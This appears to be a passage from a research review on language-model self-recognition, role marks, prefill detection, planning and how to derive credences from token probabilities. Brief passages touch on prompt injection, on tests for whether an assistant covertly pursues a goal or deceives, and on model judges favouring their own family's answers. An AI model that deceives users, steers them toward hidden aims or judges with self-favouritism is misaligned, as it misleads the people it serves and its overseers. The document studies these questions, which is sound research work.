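A model's ability does not reliably predict either level. The level a model reaches has almost no correlation (0.07) with its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and only a moderate correlation (0.42) with its total number of parameters.

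### Editing the mark

These comparisons show that recognition and the index occur together, but not that one depends on the other. To test for dependence, the researchers edited the internal states of six recognising models. They tested one of these models both with and without written reasoning.

For each layer they took the differences between the Assistant and User versions of 75 other texts and found the eight directions along which the differences were largest. They then ran a test message in both roles. To *remove* the mark, they gave the Assistant version the User version's values along those eight directions and left everything else as it was. If x is the state they edited, y the state from the other run and B the matrix of the eight directions, the new state is

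x + (y − x)BBᵀ.

To *install* the mark, they did the reverse, copying the Assistant values into a User message. They never edited the role label itself. As a control, they made the same replacement along eight random directions.

The table gives the share of "you" answers before any edit, and how much of the gap between the two roles each edit closed.

| Model | "You", own role | "You", User role | Removal | Removal, random directions | Installation |
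|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0.80 | 0.04 | 100% | 2% | 65% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | 0.97 | 0.00 | 99% | 3% | 71% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.77 | 0.00 | 99% | −6% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.99 | 0.00 | 97% | −1% | 52% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 0.41 | 0.09 | 130% | 36% | 126% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 0.24 | 0.05 | 90% | 21% | 103% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.38 | 0.00 | 100% | −2% | 9% |

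After removal, no model answered "you" for more than 7 percent of the messages in its own role. Random directions had little effect except in MiMo and EXAONE, where the original gap was small. Installation worked less consistently and did almost nothing in GLM-5.3-Flash.

The edits also connect the index to the output distribution. Removing the direction on the message itself eliminated 74 to 94 percent of the divergence between the Assistant and User versions, while removing random directions eliminated at most 8 percent. For these models, the edits largely settle which internal difference produces the divergence, which measuring the divergence alone could not do.

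The method guarantees part of removal's success, because copying *every* difference from the User version would make the model answer almost as if the message were the user's, whatever those differences represent. It is informative that eight directions are enough, since a hidden state usually has thousands. After the edit, every model could still report the last number in the message with at least 93 percent accuracy. This rules out damage from the edit, but the eight directions could still contain information about the content, because the copied values come from a message with the same content.

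A stronger test uses a game in which one player, the setter, thinks of a secret number and the other guesses it. A message announces that its writer is the setter, and the model then makes the next move. The model should reply "Go ahead" if the announcement is in its own role, and guess a number if it is in the user's. It is never asked who wrote the message. Four of the six models played correctly before any edit, and the edits changed the moves of all four. After the mark was removed, gpt-oss-120b no longer acted as the setter in any of the 100 games. Installing the mark in the user's announcement raised the share of games in which gpt-oss-20b acted as the setter by 56 or 72 percentage points, depending on the instructions. MiMo and EXAONE were excluded because they acted as the setter in nearly every trial game, whoever had made the announcement.

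Li and colleagues emphasise that no edit moved a model's role in the wrong direction. An edit could hardly have done so, because in the trial games the models that qualified always acted as the setter after their own announcement and never after the user's. Five of the 18 edits had no effect. The comparison with random directions is more convincing, since edits in random directions changed the share of games in which a model acted as the setter by at most two percentage points.

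Installation also matters in practice. A model that attributes a user's message to itself is making an error much like the one prompt injection exploits, in which a model treats instructions hidden in a document as instructions from the user.

### The empty reasoning block

The most serious doubt about the study is that the index may respond to a difference in formatting as well as to the role. Many reasoning models write their working between two special markers before they answer. Some chat templates insert these markers into earlier Assistant messages even when there is no working to put between them. Qwen3.8-27B's template does this for Assistant messages but not for User or System messages, so the Assistant version of a text differs from the other two by the empty markers as well as the name of the role.

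When the researchers used the template's option to leave the block out, the self-index in Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning shrank from all 64 layers to nine in the first fifth of the model. The probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10. By the study's criteria, the model would then have neither a self-index nor self-reference.

| Message given to Qwen3.8-27B | "You", without reasoning | "You", with reasoning |
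|---|---|---|
| Assistant role, empty block | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Assistant role, no block | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| User role, no block | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| User role, empty block | no result reported | no result reported |

This is the two-by-two design for separating a word from a concept, with one row missing. Without reasoning, the role label alone raises the probability of "you" by only 0.06, and adding the block raises it by another 0.69. With reasoning, the label accounts for most of the increase. The missing row would show whether the block can make the model answer "you" about a user's message. If it can, the model is responding to formatting that usually accompanies its own messages.

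All seven models that show recognition have templates that add formatting before an earlier Assistant message, so in the main arrangement "no recognition without added formatting" is as true as "no recognition without a self-index".

Li and colleagues reply that installing the mark makes models claim a User message as their own, even though User messages have no such formatting. But the installed values come from a run in which the formatting was present, so they may encode "this follows an empty block" just as well as "this is mine". They also reply that two models, Microsoft's phi-4 and IBM's Granite-4.1-30B, have an index although their templates add nothing. This shows that an index can exist without the formatting, but neither model recognises its own messages. A third check kept the block but adjusted the position numbers of the later tokens to remove the shift caused by the extra tokens.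 The probability of "you" stayed at 0.79, so the shift is not the cause.

The best reply comes from the two gpt-oss models, whose templates add two tokens before an Assistant message. When the researchers prevented all later positions from attending to these tokens, the share of "you" answers fell from 0.77 to 0.61 in the smaller model and from 0.97 to 0.94 in the larger one. Removing the index still eliminated the "you" answers. Gemma 4 31B adds to the evidence because it recognises its messages in the natural order even though its template marks the three roles only by name.

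So recognition doesn't always need extra formatting. The role label is enough or nearly enough in gpt-oss and Gemma, but in Qwen3.8-27B it is enough only with reasoning. There is no comparable test for the other four models that show recognition. The results are still consistent with the claim that recognition depends on the index, since the two disappeared together in Qwen3.8-27B. But they weaken the comparison between models. Qwen3.8-27B has an index, while Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, which share its architecture, don't. The researchers conjecture that training in which a model acts as an agent produced the index. However, the two older models' templates don't add the block, and without the block and without reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B looks much like them. Giving the older models the same block would be an easy way to distinguish the effect of training from that of the template.

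The block could also count as a legitimate cue. If a template reliably inserts it before the model's own messages, a model that uses it does distinguish its own messages from others, which is all the functional definition requires. But the claim is then about the model together with its template, and changing the template may change the result.

### Recognising text by its style

Testing for actual authorship requires the opposite design, in which the label stays the same and the text changes. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) showed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct short summaries of news articles and asked whether it had written them, with "Me" and "Someone else" as the possible answers. The model gave "Me" a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries at ordinary sampling temperatures and close to zero for human-written ones.

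The model seems to judge whether it *could* have written a text rather than recognize its own writing, since it was about as confident that it had written a base model's summaries as it was about its own. G. had the model write summaries as 22 different personas, using system prompts such as "You are pirate", and then asked it about them both as the ordinary Assistant and as each persona. As the Assistant, it gave "Me" a probability of 0.89 for the librarian's summaries and 0.05 for the pirate's, although the same model had written both.

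A difference in entropy predicts these answers well. Let H(Assistant) be the average entropy of the model's predictions as it reads a persona's summary in its ordinary role, and H(persona) the average when it reads the same summary under that persona's prompt. The entropy gap is

H(Assistant) − H(persona).

A large gap means that the Assistant's predictions of what comes next in the text are much less certain than the persona's. Across the 22 personas, the gap and the probability of "Me" have a correlation of −0.81. Post-trained models generally have low entropy on text they generate themselves, but the model does not simply answer "Me" whenever its entropy is low. For example, it has very low entropy on the Declaration of Independence because it has memorised the text, yet it correctly answers that someone else wrote it.

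When the judge is a persona, the results are less symmetrical. As the pirate, the model gives "Me" a probability of 0.97 for the dragon's summaries, but as the dragon it gives only 0.30 for the pirate's. The obvious extension of the entropy gap, which compares the judging persona with the persona that wrote the text, works for judges that resemble the Assistant, such as the professor, and fails for the pirate, the dragon or Shakespeare. For these a better predictor is

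H(Assistant) − H(judge),

both measured on the text in question. A distinctive persona thus tends to claim a text if it predicts the text with more certainty than the Assistant does, whoever wrote it.

G. then tried each of the 22 personas in place of the Assistant as the standard of comparison. For seven of the eight most distinctive judges, the Assistant ranked among the top three of the 23 candidates, though not always first. Chance would put it in the top three about 13 percent of the time. For judges that resemble the Assistant, it ranked between 15th and 22nd. No standard, including the base model, worked for the Assistant's own judgments.

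G. speculates that the model compares the hypothesis that its current persona wrote the text with the hypothesis that the Assistant did. The evidence comes from one model and is mostly correlational. In the only intervention, pushing the early internal states in a direction associated with low entropy raised the probability of "Me" to about 0.99, and pushing them the other way lowered it to about 0.05, for both the model's own summaries and human ones. The intervention therefore changes how likely the model is to answer "Me", and at these extremes the model can no longer tell the two kinds of text apart, but it doesn't isolate the mechanism by which the model normally does so.

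Still, the study changes how to interpret a correct answer to "Did you write this?". Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct recognises the Assistant's style, and it rejects its own text if a prompt has changed the style enough. Li and colleagues test whether a model recognises a label, and a model could pass one test and fail the other. Neither study varies style and label independently. An experimenter could do this by placing the model's own text and someone else's in both the Assistant and User roles, then checking whether the model's answers follow the style or the label when the two conflict.

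### Signatures that an observer can read

Researchers also speak of a model's identity when they can tell from its outputs which model it is. In *Reach Into The CHOIR*, Wigler and Tsfasman (2026) asked nine models for ranked lists of answers to 100 open-ended prompts, such as naming a meaning of life. Each model answered under five invented personality profiles. They grouped answers with similar meanings into concepts and tested whether a simple classifier could identify the model or the profile from the concepts that appeared and their ranks.

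The classifier identified the right model in 87.7 percent of 4,500 cases, where guessing would give 11 percent. It identified the right profile in only 10.1 percent. This is below the 20 percent expected from guessing among five profiles, because differences between models dominate the data, but well above the 2.4 percent the method gives when profile labels are shuffled within each model. With the model held fixed, it identified the right profile in 32.3 percent of cases. So a persona prompt changes what a model brings up, but the underlying model has a much larger effect. The balance between the two varies by model, with the classifier recognising GPT-4.1 in 98.8 percent of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 69.4 percent.

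These results come from long personality profiles and sampled lists, not token probabilities. A pirate persona would probably be easier to detect, at least for an observer who looks at the wording as well as the concepts.

A signature of this kind does not show whether a model treats any text as its own. A classifier can identify a model by its favourite concepts even if they have no effect on how the model handles its own messages, just as an expert can identify the writer of a letter by the handwriting even if the writer has forgotten the letter.

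A third use of the word concerns only the prompt. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) use "persona" and "identity" interchangeably for a description that the model should adopt, such as "good student" or "Asian student". They changed one word of the description and asked a small Llama model the MMLU questions. On average, the probability of the right answer was 0.27 percentage points lower with negative descriptions than with positive ones. This difference is small, though highly statistically significant with some 14,000 questions. It measures how the model responds to a description of a student and does not establish whether the model has a self.

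### What a functional self leaves out

Li and colleagues set experience aside at the start because no accepted test can establish from outside whether a system has experiences or what they are like. Their results are not evidence for or against experience. A mail program that shows sent and received messages in different colours also distinguishes its user's messages from other people's, and nobody takes this as a sign of experience.

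A functional self in their sense need not persist either. Every test takes place within one conversation. Suppose a user switches to a different model halfway through and the software keeps the earlier replies under the Assistant label. The new model would presumably mark those replies as its own, because the index follows the label. The index picks out a role in a conversation, which different models can fill in turn. The experiment doesn't test whether a model has anything that continues from one conversation to the next, or from one version to its successor.

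The index also does not imply self-interest. In the number game, the models act on the fact that an announcement is in their role, but they have nothing at stake. To test for self-interest, a researcher would have to show that a model chooses differently when its own outputs or its own continuation would benefit. Even then, there may be a simpler explanation. For example, Wigler and Tsfasman note that models acting as judges can favour answers from their own model family. This looks like partiality, but a judge that merely prefers a familiar style would do the same, so the experimenter would need answers in that style from other sources as a control.

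## Testing a claim about intention

After "The sun rises in the", almost any language model gives "east" a probability close to 1. Such a sharply peaked distribution doesn't show that the model intended to write the word, because an intention also requires a state that was fixed in advance and guides the output. If there is such a state, then after someone interferes with it, the output should either return to its earlier course or contain a measurable sign that it has left that course.

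In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model's internal state as a plan only if it causes a later word and shapes the text leading up to that word. Being able to predict later tokens from the state is not enough. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, someone who could read its internal states could predict many of its later tokens, although the task requires no planning. When a model completes "The capital of Texas", it may already represent "Austin", but this does not count as a plan because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

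### Entropy on a model's own text

To look for intentions, Asvin G. and Lindsey ask more broadly whether a model's output distribution differs when it continues its own text. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct has lower entropy on its own chat replies than on web text, but this doesn't answer the question because the two kinds of text also differ in subject and format. They therefore had five models read their own and each other's replies to the same 20 open-ended questions, such as how vaccines work. They report that, across model families and sizes, entropy is three to four times lower on a model's own text.

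The reciprocal design is needed because some models write more predictable text than others. Suppose models A and B both have an entropy of 0.3 nats on A's replies and 0.9 on B's. Testing only A would suggest that it recognises its own writing, when A's replies are more predictable for both models. If each model instead has 0.3 nats on its own replies and 0.9 on the other's, the difference depends on whether the model being tested wrote the replies.

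Asvin G. and Lindsey also compared stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies, and direct preference optimisation, which trains it on pairs of replies ranked by quality, were enough to produce some of the effect. This is surprising because both methods use a fixed set of texts, so the model never has to continue from what it has just written during training. The researchers don't have a full explanation. The effect is strongest when the model answers as the ordinary Assistant and weaker when a system prompt gives it another character.

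They call this implicit recognition of the model's own text. But a model's own text is sampled from its predictions, so it is about as predictable as those predictions imply, and predictability alone may be enough to lower the entropy.

### How surprise changes entropy

The surprise of a token is S = −ln P(token), where P is the model's next-token distribution just before that token. If the model samples its own text at temperature 1, the average surprise equals the entropy H. Text from other sources usually has a higher average surprise.

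To see what surprise does to the next prediction, the researchers kept a context fixed, added one token from a chosen rank in the distribution, and measured the new entropy. Over many contexts the results roughly followed a line,

ΔH/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β,

where ΔH is the change in entropy from one position to the next. The slope a was similar for the base model on web text, the post-trained model on web text and the post-trained model in a chat. In all three, an unexpectedly surprising token raised the entropy of the next prediction and an unexpectedly predictable one lowered it. The researchers could also raise or lower the output entropy by pushing the internal states along directions that track surprise.

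This relation explains how entropy changes when a base model writes. At temperature 1, S − H averages zero, so with β near zero the entropy should stay level, as it did in the base version of Llama-3.1-70B. At a lower temperature, the average surprise is smaller than the entropy. With probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20, for example, a temperature of 0.5 gives an average surprise of 0.30 nats, compared with an entropy of 0.50. The entropy should therefore fall as the text goes on at a lower temperature, and it did. This means a base model's entropy can fall on its own text without the model recognizing that it wrote it.

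In a chat, the post-trained model also has a strongly negative β, meaning that its entropy falls even after a token that is exactly as surprising as expected. This is the best evidence in these data for something beyond surprise. However, according to the paper, the chat measurements were taken at the end of the prompt, where a reply begins, while the web measurements were taken within passages. The first tokens of a reply may narrow the next prediction more than tokens elsewhere do. Measuring β in the middle of a reply, and at the start of a reply written by another model, would separate the effect of position from the effects of format and authorship.

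Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that the effects could build on each other. Post-training makes the model more confident on text in the Assistant format, so its replies contain more low-surprise tokens, which lower the entropy further by the same mechanism as in base models. If that is right, low entropy on a model's own text reliably indicates familiarity, but it indicates authorship only if no other source produces equally familiar text.

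### Settling on a topic

The evidence that bears most directly on intention comes from eight requests that leave the topic open, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting." The others ask for a sport, a chemical element, an art form, a technology, a historical figure, a philosopher and an invention. Asvin G. and Lindsey sampled 50 replies to each request from both the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-70B and recorded the topics. For all eight requests, the post-trained model used fewer different topics than the base model, and it chose its most common topic more often than the base model chose its own.

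They describe this as lower semantic entropy, which is the entropy of the distribution over topics instead of tokens. If 45 of 50 replies are about pizza and five are about sushi, the semantic entropy is 0.33 nats. If the replies cover ten topics with five replies each, it is 2.30 nats. A model can have low semantic entropy and still be uncertain about its first token. For example, it might be equally likely to open with "One food" or "A food" but always name pizza.

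They conclude that the model commits to a topic before its first token. Part of this follows from how such models work. The model's internal state before the first token depends only on the prompt, so it is identical in all 50 runs, apart from rounding. Any difference in topic between replies must therefore come from sampling. This means the model can have settled on one topic before it starts writing only if nearly every run ends up with that topic, which is what low semantic entropy indicates.

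A reply's topic can be predictable from the start even if no state of the model guides the reply towards it before the topic is named. A model might carry no topic forward as it writes, and work out "pizza" from the request only when it reaches the point where it must name a food. It would do this the same way every time, so all 50 replies would be about pizza.

Bigelow and colleagues restarted replies from each position, which can show when an outcome becomes predictable. They suggest that if a seemingly unimportant token changes the outcome, the model may be deciding as it writes instead of following a plan. In one of their illustrations, "Billy woke up in a" might lead to a story about a holiday and "Billy woke up in the" to science fiction. For the food request, the experimenter would restart the reply at every token before the food's name, including after improbable openings. If the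 topic stayed the same each time, it would be stable against changes in wording. But a model that recalculates the topic from the request would produce the same result, so the experimenter has to interfere with the topic itself.

### Starting the reply on another topic

Asvin G. and Lindsey did this with a prefill. They paired each open request with a specific one, such as "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". They then took the first few tokens of the model's most probable reply to the specific request, here "Haggis is", and placed them after each of the two requests. They let the model continue ten times per condition and measured the average entropy of tokens 6 to 300.

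In the post-trained model, entropy was higher after the open request, where the prefill departs from the topic the model would probably have chosen. One sentence in the paper gives the opposite direction, but this is almost certainly a slip, since it contradicts the figure, the section's heading and the later discussion. The difference was in the same direction in all eight pairs, which would happen by chance with a probability of 0.008. The base model showed the reverse pattern.

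Because the prefill is the model's own writing, an unfamiliar style can't explain the rise. Nor can the general narrowing that post-training causes, since both conditions use the same post-trained model. (That narrowing remains a good explanation of *why* the model has so few topics, but it is compatible with either a stored topic or one that the model recalculates.)

Surprise is harder to rule out. The words "Haggis is" are expected after a request to describe haggis but unexpected after a request to think of a food, and unexpected tokens raise later entropy even in base models. The reversal in the base model doesn't exclude this explanation, because the effect depends on surprise relative to entropy. Suppose the base model has an entropy of 3.0 nats when it names a food and gives haggis a probability of 0.02. The surprise is 3.9 nats, only 30 percent above the entropy. If the post-trained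 model has an entropy of 0.3 nats and gives haggis a probability of 0.001, the surprise is 6.9 nats, or 23 times the entropy. With the same slope a, the disturbance should be far larger in the post-trained model. Surprise doesn't explain why the base model's entropy was lower after the open request, and it is unclear whether a few surprising tokens could affect the next 300.

The researchers suggest that the prefill narrows the base model's otherwise unconstrained reply. That would explain a fall compared with an open request without a prefill, but the comparison is with a specific request, which has already narrowed the reply to haggis.

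The prefill's wording may also fit one request better than another. Someone asked to think of a food would more naturally begin "A food I find interesting is" than "Haggis is". The odd opening could make the model less certain how to continue, even if haggis were its favourite topic.

### A control matched for likelihood

Answering both objections requires a prefill that is just as improbable and awkward but stays on the usual topic. Suppose the model usually chooses pizza, and the total log-probability of "Haggis is" after the open request is −9 nats. The experimenter writes many unusual openings about pizza, computes the probability of each after the same request, and keeps those that also come to about −9 nats and have a similar length. The surprise account and the commitment account then make different predictions:

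| Prefill after "Think of a food" | Log-probability, nats | Later entropy if only surprise matters | Later entropy if only the topic matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza, usual opening | −2 | low | low |
| Pizza, unusual opening | −9 | high | low |
| Haggis | −9 | high | high |

The important comparison is between the last two rows. It should use several openings for each topic, because two prefills can have the same total even if one contains a single very surprising token and the other contains several mildly surprising ones.

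Text about haggis may also be less predictable than text about pizza. To control for this, the experimenter can add an open request that the model usually answers with haggis, perhaps "Think of a Scottish food", and use pizza as the unexpected topic. Each topic is then expected once and unexpected once, so differences between the topics cancel in the average. The experimenter can also examine replies in which the model chose an unusual topic by sampling. If entropy rises there too, the rise reflects an unlikely topic and doesn't depend on anyone having tampered with the reply.

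Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used part of this design in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They asked models to choose between two options, such as indie games and blockbuster games, and kept the questions that a model answered the same way across seven rewordings. They then inserted text containing an argument for or against the model's usual choice. Both kinds of text are foreign, so a response that depends only on whether text is foreign should be equally common after each.

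Models moved away from the inserted position much more often when it opposed their usual choice, with odds ratios from 6.5 to 32.4 in individual models. But a model that stores no earlier choice and gives its usual answer each time would also produce this pattern.

The direction of the argument had less effect on whether models said that the text wasn't theirs. In 32 to 40 percent of trials, Claude Opus 4.5 either returned to its usual choice without identifying the text as foreign or identified the text as foreign and went along with it. A study that uses prefills should therefore report separately what the model says about the text and what it does next.

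### Editing the stored request

Asvin G. and Lindsey also asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct directly. They told it that the start of its reply had a 50 percent chance of being prefilled, and asked it to answer the question, analyse its answer and end with a verdict. To find out what the verdict depends on, they used activation patching, which replaces internal states from one run with the corresponding states from another.

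As a transformer processes a text, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them, through attention, to process later tokens. After the model had written its answer, the researchers replaced the stored results for the user's request with those from the paired request. They left the text of the conversation and the states at the answer unchanged.

They ran this edit in both directions:

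1. The model answered the open request freely and correctly reported no prefill. After they replaced the stored request with the one about haggis, it reported a prefill that had never happened. This worked in all eight domains for at least one choice of when to begin the edit, although beginning at the first generated token worked in only five.
2. The researchers prefilled the answer with haggis, and the model correctly reported this. Replacing the open request with the one about haggis made the report disappear. In the five domains where short prefills were reliably detected, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99 before the edit. Afterwards it was below 0.01 in four of them and 0.16 for the chemical element.

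Comparing output distributions could not have shown this, because any change to the prompt would also change how the model reads or writes the answer. Patching isolates what the model's later verdict depends on.

It also separates the verdict from the entropy effect. The researchers split the change caused by the patch into a part along the directions that track entropy and surprise and a part outside them. Adding only the first part didn't change the verdict, while adding only the second reproduced the patch's whole effect on it. So a model whose entropy rises after a prefill may still be unable to report the prefill, and a model that reports it correctly may not have used its own uncertainty to do so.

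The researchers interpret the stored states as the model's intended topic. A simpler reading is that they contain the request. After the patch, the model is in effect comparing an answer about pizza with a request about haggis, and the mismatch would look suspicious even if the model had never intended anything. To tell these readings apart, one could swap the stored states of two requests that don't name a topic but usually lead to answers on different topics. If the verdict still flips, the states must carry information about the likely topic and not only the wording of the request.

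*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tests whether a model's claim about what it intended depends on its earlier internal states. Lindsey prefilled Claude models' replies with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Claude Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey kept the request the same but added an internal representation of bread to the model's states before the prefill, the model more often said it had intended the word, and even made up a reason for it. Adding the same representation after the prefill had no similar effect. The model's answer therefore depends partly on its earlier internal states, not only on the visible text. The added representation might still work by making the earlier text seem to be about bread.

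A model's verdict is also weak evidence of what it would otherwise have written. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could detect that someone had inserted a concept into their internal states even when they could not reliably identify it. The models tended to name common, concrete concepts instead. A model that reports a prefill may similarly have detected that something is wrong without having access to an intention. A better test than a yes-or-no verdict would be to ask the model which topic it would have chosen and compare its answer with its usual topic in fresh runs.

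### Rhymes chosen in advance

Rhyming couplets offer a clearer test, because a writer can prepare for the last word of a line while writing the earlier ones. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added a line ending in "a starving rabbit". They found internal features (patterns of activity associated with a concept) for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed these features and added one for "green", the ending changed, but only if they did this at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a planned word made the line end with that word 70 percent of the time, and the model often restructured the rest of the line to fit.

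This evidence meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, since the state causes a later word and shapes the words leading up to it. But the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed some, or the model doesn't always plan.

Results from other models vary. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict the coming rhyme from the model's state at the line break. The classifiers worked in the largest models they tested from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They then replaced that state with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63 percent of the new lines took the other rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none did, although replacing the state at the last word of the *first* line worked well. Those two models carry information about the rhyme at the line break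 but don't appear to use it there.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested four smaller models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. Adding a word's features at the line break made that word the first of the next line in 703 of 720 samples and left the rhyme unchanged. Replacing the whole state there shifted the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the edit. Jacopin takes this as a limit on where the original finding applies, not a refutation. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found that Qwen-3 models often identify a rhyme early but seldom plan far ahead.

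*What's the plan?* (2026) nevertheless reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a plan. According to Ma and Rui, that study's steering experiments locate the decisive state at the last word of the first line in most models. That state might represent a chosen ending, or only the sound the ending has to match, which the model could retrieve when it reaches the ending. The patched requests about haggis are ambiguous in the same way.

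Planning can sometimes be seen at much shorter range. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen found that the smallest Qwen-3 models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in over 80 percent of cases that required it. Switching off the features for the planned noun made the correct "an" less likely. The output probabilities revealed a case where planning would help, and the intervention showed that a representation of the later word affected the choice of article.

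### From a topic to a goal

For eight simple requests, the output distributions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct support the claim that the model is largely committed to a topic before it begins its reply. Here, "committed" means that the topic is stable across runs and that departing from it makes the later text less predictable. Calling this an intention in the stronger sense requires the matched prefills and a patch that changes the likely topic without changing the request.

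A system pursues a goal, rather than just favoring a topic, if it reaches the same result by different means when someone blocks the usual one. A researcher who suspects that a shopping assistant is trying to sell a particular brand could remove the brand's price advantage, then its good reviews, and see whether the assistant finds new reasons to recommend it. A high probability for the brand's name in one conversation would not be enough to show a goal, because the assistant might recommend the brand out of habit or because the product is good. The researcher would also need to change which brand is best for the customer, since an assistant that follows the customer's interests should then change its recommendation.

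Showing that a model deceives also requires evidence about truth. The model must produce a falsehood while representing the facts correctly, and the falsehood must serve to mislead. Evidence that a model has committed to a topic is not enough, because it could write only true sentences about that topic.

Testing for purposes that last across conversations requires a different kind of experiment. The stored states that Asvin G. and Lindsey edited belong to one conversation, and a new conversation starts without them. A lasting purpose would have to depend on the model's parameters or on notes that the software carries over. A researcher would start many separate conversations, with and without access to those notes, and check whether the model's choices contribute to the same result when none of the conversations includes a request for it.

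## Getting from a token probability to a degree of belief

To show that a model deceives, we need to know what it believes. Beliefs come in degrees. A person may be almost certain that Paris is in France but only fairly confident that it will rain tomorrow. Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and measure it from 0 to 1.

Deriving a credence from a token probability requires a bridge principle, a stated rule that connects the two. Both use a scale from 0 to 1, but a credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, which stays the same whether someone expresses it in English or French, with "Yes" or with "Sure". If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.80 after "Did David Fincher direct *Fight Club*?", that number is the probability of one particular word, and we need a bridge principle to conclude from it that the model is 80 percent confident that he did.

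### Three bridge principles

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street examine three such rules and reject all of them. An invented output distribution for the question about Fincher shows how the rules differ:

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Yes | 0.50 |
| yes | 0.10 |
| Sure | 0.05 |
| No | 0.20 |
| no | 0.05 |
| probably | 0.06 |
| unsure | 0.02 |
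| all others | 0.02 |

The *simple* principle equates the credence in a proposition X with the probability of one token:

cr(X) = P("Yes" | question) = 0.50.

This ignores "yes", "Sure" and other ways of agreeing, so it suffers from the competition between wordings that Holtzman and colleagues described.

The *additive* principle therefore adds up all the tokens that affirm the proposition:

cr(X) = Σ P(affirming token | question) = 0.50 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.65.

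A model also gives some probability to tokens that neither affirm nor deny anything, such as "triangle", and the additive principle in effect counts these against the proposition. Suppose a safety filter makes the model begin with a refusal half the time and halves every other probability. The credence would drop from 0.65 to 0.325, even though the ratio between the probabilities of affirmation and denial stays the same.

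The *normalised* principle removes this effect by dividing by the total for affirmations and denials:

cr(X) = P(affirm) / [P(affirm) + P(deny)] = 0.65 / 0.90 = 0.72.

A refusal that halves all the other probabilities leaves this number unchanged. But the principle also discards "probably" and "unsure", which, unlike "triangle", express an attitude to the proposition. Keeling and Street argue that if "Yes" counts because of its meaning, these words must count too. In the example, their combined probability is only 0.08, so leaving them out matters little. It matters a great deal if "unsure" has a probability of 0.90, "Yes" 0.09 and "No" 0.01, because the normalised credence is then 0.90 even though the model answers "unsure" nine times out of ten.

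One could try to include the hedges by giving each a value. If "probably" stands for a credence of 0.7 and "unsure" for 0.5, the weighted average in the original example is

(0.65 × 1 + 0.06 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.5) / 0.98 = 0.716.

Nothing in the model justifies the 0.7, and the calculation assumes that every "Yes" expresses complete certainty. It also mixes the confidence that a word expresses with the probability of the word itself, and Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine the two.

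Any rule of this kind can also assign different credences to the same proposition depending on how the question is worded. A model may give 0.72 after "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and 0.60 after "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", but a single credence can't have both values. Averaging over wordings doesn't solve this, because the average depends on which wordings the researcher includes and how they are weighted. At a minimum, a study should report the range over several ordinary wordings. If that range runs from 0.55 to 0.80, a difference between 0.72 for one proposition and 0.65 for another is not evidence of a difference in belief.

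The temperature setting also changes the number. In the example, the normalised credence of 0.72 becomes 0.86 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.65 at a temperature of 2. A credence should depend on the model, not on a setting the user chooses. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, because training corrected the model's predictions at that setting. This is a good reason for a base model but a weaker one for a post-trained model, whose later training may not have aimed at accurate probabilities.

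### Assent compared with dissent

Hofweber and colleagues defend a rule very close to the normalised principle in *Are language models rational?*. They consider using the total probability of assent, as in the additive principle, but reject it because a model may also reply that it cannot discuss the subject. Their final definition compares assent with dissent after a fixed question, "Is it the case that p?":

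cr(p) = P(assent) / [P(assent) + P(dissent)].

With the invented distribution this again gives 0.72. They also offer an approximation that uses only "Yes" and "No", which gives 0.50/0.70 = 0.71.

Their definition covers whole replies, such as "I couldn't agree more", as well as single tokens. They exclude hedged replies, even emphatic ones like "I am quite sure that p", because researchers may want to test whether a model expresses certainty only when its credence is high, as a rational speaker should. If hedges helped define the credence, they could not serve as an independent check on it.

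This is a good answer to the charge that the exclusion is arbitrary. It doesn't help much with the model that nearly always answers "unsure", which still gets a credence of 0.90. A researcher could report that the model's credence and its hedges conflict, but would not know which to trust. Fixing the question also stipulates a wording without showing that it measures belief better than the alternatives. "Is it the case that p?" has the advantage of working for any proposition, but that doesn't make its answers a better guide to belief than answers to an ordinary question.

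The definition doesn't require a model's credences to be coherent. A researcher gets the credences in p and not-p from separate questions, so they may not add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues treat this as a possible fault in the model, not in the definition. To explain why it would be a fault, they use the philosopher James Joyce's (1998) argument about accuracy. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between credences and truth values (1 for true, 0 for false), and lower scores are better. Suppose a model has credences of 0.72 in p and 0.40 in not-p. Subtracting 0.06 from each gives 0.66 and 0.34, which add up to 1 and have a lower Brier score whether p is true or false.

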